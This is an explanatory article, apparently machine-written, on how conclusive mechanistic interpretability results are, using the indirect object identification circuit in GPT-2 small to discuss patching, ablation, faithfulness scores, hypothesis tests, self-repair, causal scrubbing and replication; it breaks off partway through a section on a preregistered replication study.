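# How conclusive mechanistic interpretability results are, and how to judge one study against another

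## What does a study of a network's internals claim, and when would it be conclusive?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but they don't write the resulting computation themselves and mostly do not understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining it into three steps: break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

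Most of the difficulty lies in testing claims about a network's internals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same network. Each looked credible until a third study found that both were only partly right. To judge such a dispute, a reader has to know exactly what each study claimed, which is surprisingly hard to determine.

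### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by doing arithmetic in a series of stages called layers. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can study or alter separately. It may be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces on a given input.

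Engineers chose these components for their own reasons, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a pattern a feature only if it predicts the property and also has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that property. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour.

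Two common tools observe a network without changing it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers train it without labels, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

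Two other tools intervene on the network's activations. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as its average over many inputs, to see what the network does worse without it. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

### A worked case: the indirect object study

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one small skill of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The skill is called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, who appears twice. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. The names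 came from a list of 100, and the places and objects from short lists of common words.

They scored the model by its logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Both figures compare only those two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which marked each single-token answer right or wrong, put the same model's accuracy at 79.7%. So even the claim that GPT-2 small can do this task needs a stated measure before anyone studies the model's internals.

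A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the 144 heads carry out this algorithm. They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of patching that alters only the signal running from one component to another. They took the replacement signals from sentences on the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. In the table, a head "attends" to a token when it draws information from that token's position.

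| Group of heads | Number | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same repetition signal by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
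| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up the repetition signal and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Do the copying when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The researchers were surprised to find the last group. When they ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

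### Five claims of rising strength

A study like this one can support several different statements, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. Information can be read from a component.
2. The component affects the behaviour.
3. A set of components suffices for the behaviour.
4. The components carry out a named algorithm.
5. No rival algorithm fits as well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of evidence: observing a correlation, changing something and watching the result, and determining what would have happened on one particular input. The weaker kinds do not support the stronger conclusions. For example, patching results are usually averages over many prompts, so they do not by themselves show why the model answered as it did on a single one.

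Some studies claim that particular information can be read from a network's internals. Their evidence is a probe that succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, or some other measured association. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads place 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average, and that the more a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's score (a correlation above 0.81). A comparison is needed to rule out that such an association is common throughout the network, or that it comes from the probe rather than the network. When the researchers passed names through the weights of each Name Mover Head, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. These results don't show that the network uses the information, because a name in the prompt is easy to read from the early layers whether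 or not anything later depends on it.

**Affecting the behaviour.** Ablation or patching has to change the output, and the study has to rule out that any disturbance of similar size at the same place would also have changed it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how serious this alternative explanation can be. He put a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a certain wrong option, which raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then tested whether the models' later explanations of their answers drew on the hint. In one model he found a direction in the activations that tracked the hint almost perfectly, and altering it changed the output more than altering a random direction of matched geometry did. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which carried no information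 about the hint, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

The relevant measure is therefore the effect of the intervention minus the effect of a matched control. In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position gave less than 8% of that drop. These heads seem to pass on information about where the repeated name first stood, and very little about which name it was.

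To test whether a set of components suffices for a behaviour, researchers keep that set, ablate the rest and check whether the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full network's. The IOI circuit found by Wang and colleagues retains 87% of the full logit difference. Even with a high score, a different set might do as well or, less obviously, components the experimenter left running might contribute to the result. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left running the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They therefore have evidence that 26 heads nearly suffice given all the MLPs. A component in a sufficient set may also be unnecessary. The Name Mover Heads do the copying in the intact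 model, but the model copies almost as well without them.

Some studies claim that a circuit carries out a particular algorithm. The circuit could give the right answers by different steps, so researchers have to rule this out by altering the intermediate steps. If a component is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values, then making the same change to that value in the algorithm and in the network should change both outputs in the same way. Researchers call an algorithm that passes such tests a causal abstraction of the network.

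Wang and colleagues did something close to this with the S-Inhibition Heads. They patched in outputs that carried the correct or the inverted position of the repeated name, combined with its correct, random or inverted identity. With both correct the logit difference was 3.55. With both inverted it was −3.16, so that the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The six results fit a simple sum, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. (Position counts as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted; identity counts as 1, 0 or −1.)

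This is strong evidence that the heads steer the choice of name. It also shows that the three-step algorithm is less detailed than the mechanism, because most of the effect depends on position, which the step "discard any name that occurs twice" leaves out.

The algorithm does worse on sentences outside the templates. Suppose both names occur twice, because an extra sentence saying that Mary had a good day comes between the couple's trip to the store and John handing over the milk. The algorithm discards repeated names, so it has none left to output. The model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time in this case, compared with 0.7% normally, and a control with a third "John" in place of the second "Mary" produced no such increase. But the model still ranked "Mary" higher about three times in four, which the algorithm does not explain. Wang and colleagues state that their analysis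 does not cover this case.

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions rule out all but one candidate. An experiment can fall short of this by narrowing the candidates only to a group that it cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which a magnet can tell apart but looking or weighing cannot. To claim that an explanation is identifiable, researchers need a list or a defined class of rivals, and then either an experiment for which the rivals predict different results or a proof that they cannot all fit the evidence. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller circuit, but did not compare their algorithm with another algorithm. Untested rivals are a real concern, since Lan and colleagues cite work arguing that several distinct circuits can match one behaviour equally well.

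### What "conclusive" means

A result is conclusive if the evidence would have come out differently had any of the rival explanations been true. This applies only to a stated claim about a stated network, over a stated range of inputs and against a stated set of rival explanations, so no study is conclusive as a whole. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of SAE research, likewise assesses the evidence for each proposition in its setting instead of giving each paper a single grade.

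The IOI study shows conclusively, or nearly so, that GPT-2 small scores the indirect object above the subject on these templates. It gives strong evidence that, on the same sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads influence the choice more through position than through identity. It does not establish whether other models solve the task this way, and the researchers' brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium suggested something more complicated. It offers hardly any evidence on whether the three-step algorithm beats all others.

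Papers often don't state the assumptions their claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would single out the proposed mechanism. They judged that eight of the ten used a test score, such as faithfulness, wholly or partly in place of that argument. Because the papers were hand-picked and only one person coded them, the review can't show how common this practice is, but the logical objection to it holds however common it is. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", so their figure probably reflects loose wording as much as mistaken belief.

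A claim can be false, or it can be true but incomplete, and the difference matters. The ablation that exposed the backup heads refuted the claim that only the three Name Mover Heads can copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues do not explain what the MLPs contribute or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, but these gaps do not make the rest of their account wrong. Barez and colleagues regard such incompleteness as normal in the field, where an analysis finds a real causal pathway but misses others that contribute to the same behaviour.

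A claim may also be too vague to test. "This circuit is responsible for indirect object identification" could mean that the circuit affects the behaviour, is enough to produce it, or carries out the algorithm, so a critic who finds a 27th head with some influence cannot tell whether this refutes the claim. Wang and colleagues speculate that the Negative Name Mover Heads help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes. That is also too vague to test until someone specifies which inputs should produce hedging and how much.

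A failed test does not show that a claim is false, either. Eftekharizadeh takes it to show only that the claim is "not established" for the component, measure and strength of intervention that the researcher tried. For example, the backup heads have little influence on the output of the intact model, so a researcher who tested them only there could easily have decided that they had nothing to do with copying names.

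## How is a circuit claim tested, and what do the scores show?

To test a circuit claim, researchers switch off parts of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends on several choices they make along the way, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know those choices.

### From two inputs to a circuit

The test starts with a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is as similar as possible but lacks the information the behaviour depends on. For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues used their three-name sentences, which have no single right answer, as the corrupted input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a similar pair for the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19"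 with a later year. The corrupted sentence has 1901 in place of 1973, so nearly every ending is acceptable. A component that does the same thing on both inputs, such as tracking the grammar, won't show up in the test, because copying its activation from one input to the other changes nothing.

The researchers then choose a metric, F. For IOI it is the logit difference, and for Greater-Than it is the total probability of the acceptable years minus that of the unacceptable ones. Lan and colleagues warn that changing the metric, for example from logits to probabilities, can change how the components rank in importance.

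Next comes the intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the network on the corrupted input, paste in the activation that component k had on the clean input, and compute:

patching effect of k = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

Dividing this by F(clean run) − F(corrupted run) gives a scale on which 0 means no effect and 1 means that k alone restores the behaviour. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much F falls. The two directions can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, both look important when restored, but corrupting just one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour.

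Ablation also requires choosing a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a baseline. They instead used the average activation over three-name sentences built on the same template. This removes information that varies between those sentences, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps information that is constant, such as that it is copying a name. Another option, resample ablation, uses the activation from some other input. Lan and colleagues point out that a replacement can produce a spurious effect by putting the network into a state it would never normally reach, and a patch can also activate a pathway that is inactive in the intact network.

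Finally, researchers keep the components or connections whose effect is large enough, ablate everything else, and score the resulting circuit. There is no natural cutoff for how large the effect must be. ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically, has an adjustable threshold, and its developers tried a range of values.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the full model's average score, F(C) the score when only circuit C is left intact, and F(∅) the score of the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Then:

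normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0. Under one kind of ablation, the circuit scores 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5, so the faithfulness is 3.0/3.5 = 0.86. Under another kind, the same circuit scores 2.6 and the empty circuit −2.0, so the faithfulness is 4.6/6.0 = 0.77. Without the correction for the empty circuit, the two figures would have been 0.88 and 0.65, so normalising narrows the gap here but does not close it. If one study reports 0.86 and another 0.77, a reader can't conclude that the first study's circuit is better unless both ablated the rest of the network in the same way.

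Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. For the IOI circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from. Because they did not subtract an empty circuit's score, that 87% is not comparable with the normalised scores above. Shi and colleagues add that such a score is hard to interpret without a reference point. (They quote the gap as 0.2, not 0.46.)

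Wang and colleagues made one comparison that raises a problem for faithfulness as a measure. They scored a "naïve" circuit with about half of the 26 heads, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it scored better despite being less complete. Leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads may well have improved its score.

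This is why they also tested completeness. Imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, either of which can do the task. C1 alone is perfectly faithful, but as an account of the model it is half missing. To expose the omission, remove C1 from both the circuit and the model. The circuit now has nothing left, while the model still works because of C2. In general, for any set K of components taken from the circuit:

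incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has a low incompleteness score for every subset K. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They first tried random subsets, then whole groups such as all the Name Mover Heads, and found little incompleteness in either case. Then they built subsets one component at a time, always adding the one that most increased the incompleteness. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several groups and mostly made no obvious sense. The naïve circuit did visibly worse than the 26-head circuit on the first two tests, but about equally badly on the third. The 26-head circuit is therefore a better account than the naïve one, but it is still incomplete.

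Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each component v, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K that gives a high value of:

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The test removes K, a set of other components in the circuit, before removing the component being tested, because redundancy can hide that component's effect. In the example with two circuits, removing one part of C1 makes no difference until C2 has been removed. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, but the threshold was low. Removing some components changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference, or roughly 0.04.

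Lan and colleagues state a stricter condition, that removing any single component must make the circuit less faithful. C1 and C2 together meet Wang and colleagues' condition but not this one. "Minimal" therefore has at least two meanings, and a circuit with built-in redundancy can be minimal in one sense but not the other.

### Tests with a null hypothesis

These scores have no set threshold for success. Shi and colleagues replaced them with hypothesis tests. In such a test, researchers provisionally assume a statement, called the null hypothesis, and calculate how likely data at least as extreme as theirs would be if it were true. If that probability is below 5%, they reject the null hypothesis.

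They tested six published circuits, treating each as a set of connections, or edges, between components. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network, so the true circuit is known. The other four came from trained models:

- the IOI circuit, in GPT-2 small;
- the Greater-Than circuit, also in GPT-2 small;
- the Induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after an earlier "Dursley", it completes "Durs" with "ley"), in a two-layer model;
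- the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer model.

Three of the tests are strict, and their null hypotheses favour the circuit.

The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input, with a probability between 40% and 60%. Shi and colleagues found that the circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs for IOI, 10% for Docstring, 7% for Greater-Than and 3% for Induction, so all four circuits failed. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, and one with large errors in both directions could pass.

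For the original IOI score, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences before taking the difference between the circuit and the full model, so sentences where the circuit overshoots can offset those where it falls short. The circuit overshoots on 24% of sentences, at least in the set-up of Shi and colleagues, who prevented this offsetting by measuring faithfulness on each input separately.

The **independence test** ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are related to the full model's. The null hypothesis is that they are unrelated, as they should be if the circuit does all of the model's computation for the task. Shi and colleagues computed a general measure of statistical dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled the pairing many times to see how often chance alone gave a higher value. Chance gave a higher value 67% of the time for Induction,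 which passed, and about 1% of the time for IOI and Docstring, which failed, as did Greater-Than. But to three decimal places, the measured dependence was 0.001 for Induction, IOI and Docstring alike, so the different verdicts may be partly due to the amount and noisiness of the data.

**Minimality.** To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of its edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. For each real edge, the null hypothesis is that over 90% of the time, removing it changes the score more than removing a useless edge does. A circuit failed if they could reject this for even one edge, after tightening the threshold to account for the number of edges tested. Induction passed, while IOI and Greater-Than failed.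 The Docstring results are inconsistent. The main results list it as a pass, but an appendix reports that only Induction and the Tracr circuits passed and that fewer than half of the Docstring edges were significant.

Passing any of the three tests means only that the test did not reject the hypothesis that the circuit meets the ideal. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a circuit that departs from it.

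In two more flexible tests, a circuit passes only if the researchers can reject the null hypothesis that it fails. For **sufficiency**, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time, and the researchers drew 100 random circuits of each size for the comparison. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the Induction and Docstring circuits beat those containing 30%. The IOI circuit has 963 edges, so even a very large random circuit will almost always miss some of them, whereas a random circuit can easily include all 6 edges of the Induction circuit. The difference in results therefore doesn't make IOI the better circuit.

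The test for **partial necessity** compares removing the circuit with removing a random one of the same size. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage at most 90% of the time, and a circuit passes if the test rejects this. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but Docstring failed when the edges came from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model |
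|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Contradictory | Pass | Fail |

In the necessity tests for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted sentences, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit can't establish its quality by itself.

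Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges with little loss of faithfulness. So these circuits are far from random, but they contain many edges that the measured behaviour doesn't need. All these results come from one experimental set-up per circuit, and Shi and colleagues say that the circuits are not robust to changes in it.

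Later work has mostly added ways to frame such tests. Lan and colleagues use the hypothesis-testing approach to argue that large patching effects don't show that a circuit is well defined. They also cite work that treats interpretability as statistical inference, where researchers quantify their uncertainty and test an explanation against explicit alternatives. Geiger (2025) describes patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction, which makes it easier to see when two studies test different claims.

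### Why removing an important component may change little

All of these tests rely on ablation, which can understate what a component does. The best-known example is the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. Before the ablation, four already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

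Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

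McGrath and colleagues distinguish two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the final score, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when they alter the component and let all later components react. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

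They explain this with a small model in which the output is x + f, and x normally equals the input u. Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, and becomes u otherwise. Then x normally produces the whole output, but setting x to 0 has a total effect of zero because f supplies u instead. Now suppose f is always −x. Setting x to 0 again has a total effect of zero, but this time because f was already cancelling x.

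When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. They therefore caution against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

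Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this in single heads, across several model families and on ordinary text of the kind the models trained on. Their measure is:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as adding back 70%, can't make an ablation result a reliable measure of a head's importance.

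Some of the repair doesn't involve a backup component. Before it computes the logits, a language model divides its accumulated activations by a number proportional to their overall size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, so the remaining activations contribute more to the logits. For example, if the right token's logit were 15 and the rescaling raised it by 2%, it would gain 0.3, as much as the entire repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, the rescaling worked in this direction on 91% of the relevant tokens with resample ablation, 99% with average activations and 100% with zeros. So the choice of ablation affects how much compensation a study finds, as well as the circuit's score.

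Layers can also work against each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's activations, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. A layer's direct effect can therefore overstate its importance in these models, because the next layer removes part of what that layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the finding doesn't affect the IOI circuit, but it suggests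 that experience with GPT-2 may be a poor guide to other models.

A weak ablation effect has at least three possible explanations: the component may do nothing, other components may replace it, or later layers may already cancel its output. To help tell these apart, researchers can measure the component's direct effect, ablate it together with suspected backups, and check how later components respond.

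### Testing the role of a component: causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score does not test claims about what each component does. Wang and colleagues' circuit would still have scored 87% if they had swapped the labels "Duplicate Token Head" and "S-Inhibition Head". Their evidence for the components' roles comes from separate experiments, which have gaps. They did not have time to check whether the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads really compare tokens and copy positions. They also found that the Induction Heads play a different role here from the one earlier researchers named them for, but did not investigate how.

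Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test what a part of a model does as well as whether it matters. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say the method tests a hypothesis about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Such a hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head carries only the position of the repeated name, its activation on one sentence should work equally well on any other sentence with the repeated name in the same position.

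The procedure works backwards from the output. If the hypothesis gives a part of the model a role, the researchers replace that part's activation with its activation on another input, one that matches the original on the information the part supposedly carries. They do the same for everything that feeds into that part. If the hypothesis says a part is irrelevant, they use its activation on a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should survive these replacements. An ordinary faithfulness test replaces only activations outside the circuit, so it doesn't check what information the activations inside carry.

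One hypothesis about the IOI circuit is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. If so, swapping in activations with the right position and a random identity should leave the logit difference near 3.55. But the sum that Wang and colleagues fitted to their patching results predicts about 2.3. The hypothesis fails, even though the circuit contains the same heads and its faithfulness is unchanged.

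Redwood Research used the method to test its explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how a network checks whether brackets balance. It then used the results to refine those explanations. This is probably the best use of the method, because a failed swap suggests where an explanation is wrong.

An incorrect hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial examples with known answers and found that it could confirm correct hypotheses but could not reject every incorrect one. One cause is that changes in error can cancel out in the average. If a network has an error of 1.0 on each of two inputs, and the swaps change these to 0.5 and 1.5, the average is still 1.0 and the wrong hypothesis appears to explain everything. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal the problem, as it does for faithfulness.

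Vague hypotheses also pass easily. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A high score after scrubbing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allowed many swaps that could have broken the behaviour.

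## Would a second analyst find the same circuit?

A circuit that scores well in one analysis may not appear in another. A second analyst can check it in four ways, and a failure means something different in each.

| Check | What the second analyst changes | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Nothing | The original report contains an error or omits something that affects the result |
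| Change the settings | Choices on which competent analysts differ, such as the kind of ablation | The circuit depends partly on the analyst's choices |
| Change the prompts | The sample of sentences, or their wording | With a new sample of the same kind, that the data were too few or too noisy; with new wording, that the circuit may cover only the old wording |
| Change the network | The trained model | The finding may be particular to the original network, though still true of it |

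Rerunning the code is a reproduction, while the other checks are replications because they test the claim with new settings, data or networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods must identify the same mechanism across runs, because otherwise an apparent finding may be noise. But it is not obvious when two circuits count as the same mechanism, and much of the disagreement in this area is about that question.

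### Rerunning the code

Even this check can fail because of software faults, which are not evidence about the networks. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, abandoned the original code for ACDC, the automatic circuit finder, because its metric collapsed on the Pythia family of language models. They switched to a newer library, AutoCircuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also used AutoCircuit and found that one of its seven documented search objectives crashed in all 220 runs on the IOI task, the library's own standard example.

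It is hard to say how often rerunning a study would reproduce its published circuit. Lan and colleagues complain that replications and negative results are scattered over forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence, where other researchers rarely find them. They mention one organised effort, Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety papers in one place. Its members have replicated several influential AI safety papers, though this work doesn't give a success rate for circuits. They found code that was incomplete, unpublished or set to different parameters from those in the paper, all of which make a rerun harder.

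### Changing the settings

The earliest systematic evidence concerns faithfulness scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an analyst makes when ablating part of a network, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to substitute, and which positions in the text to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

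Miller and colleagues then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by ablating whole components, using average activations, and sparing only the text positions the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated edges instead. Scores were lower when they used activations from another sentence instead of averages, or when they ignored the specified positions. Edge ablation with specified positions best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, and its median score was well over 100%.

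The result also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave much higher figures for the same circuit.

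Some of these choices have no right answer because they change the question. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program. The network reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only the characters' positions. An analyst who ablates with zeros destroys that information and has to include the edge in the circuit. But positions are the same in every input, so an analyst who pastes in an activation from another input sees no effect and leaves the edge out. Three search algorithms that used the second kind of ablation seemed to make mistakes when Miller and colleagues compared their output with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when compared with the circuit that matched their own ablation.

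Two analysts can report different circuits and both be right if they use different ablation methods. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only for the part that chooses between the names.

Makou and colleagues later measured the effect of another choice, whether to keep only the circuit's edges during a test or to keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

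All of this concerns the score of a circuit that someone has already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked at whether settings also change which circuit the search returns. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, fast methods that estimate the effect of each edge from gradients instead of patching the edges one at a time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

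overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two settings of one method gave different circuits for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 small. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, with an overlap of 0.086, which works out to 3 shared edges. For IOI, two variants gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared only one edge.

The IOI comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect two failed searches to find the same circuit. The Greater-Than circuits matched the model on about 80% of inputs, so the difference between them is stronger evidence, although their sizes were so unequal that their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

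### Mahale's preregistered study

Mahale varied the settings together and asked what the variation would mean in practice. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's general logic. If a provider files an explanation based on a circuit, would a second analyst with the same system and tool file a compatible one?

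The study covers IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale preregistered it, so the analysis plan and the thresholds for success were fixed and publicly timestamped before the main runs. The design crosses seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 complete sets of choices, which Mahale calls specifications. Dropping the search objective that crashed left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit satisfied the rule for choosing a circuit's size, which left 7,561.

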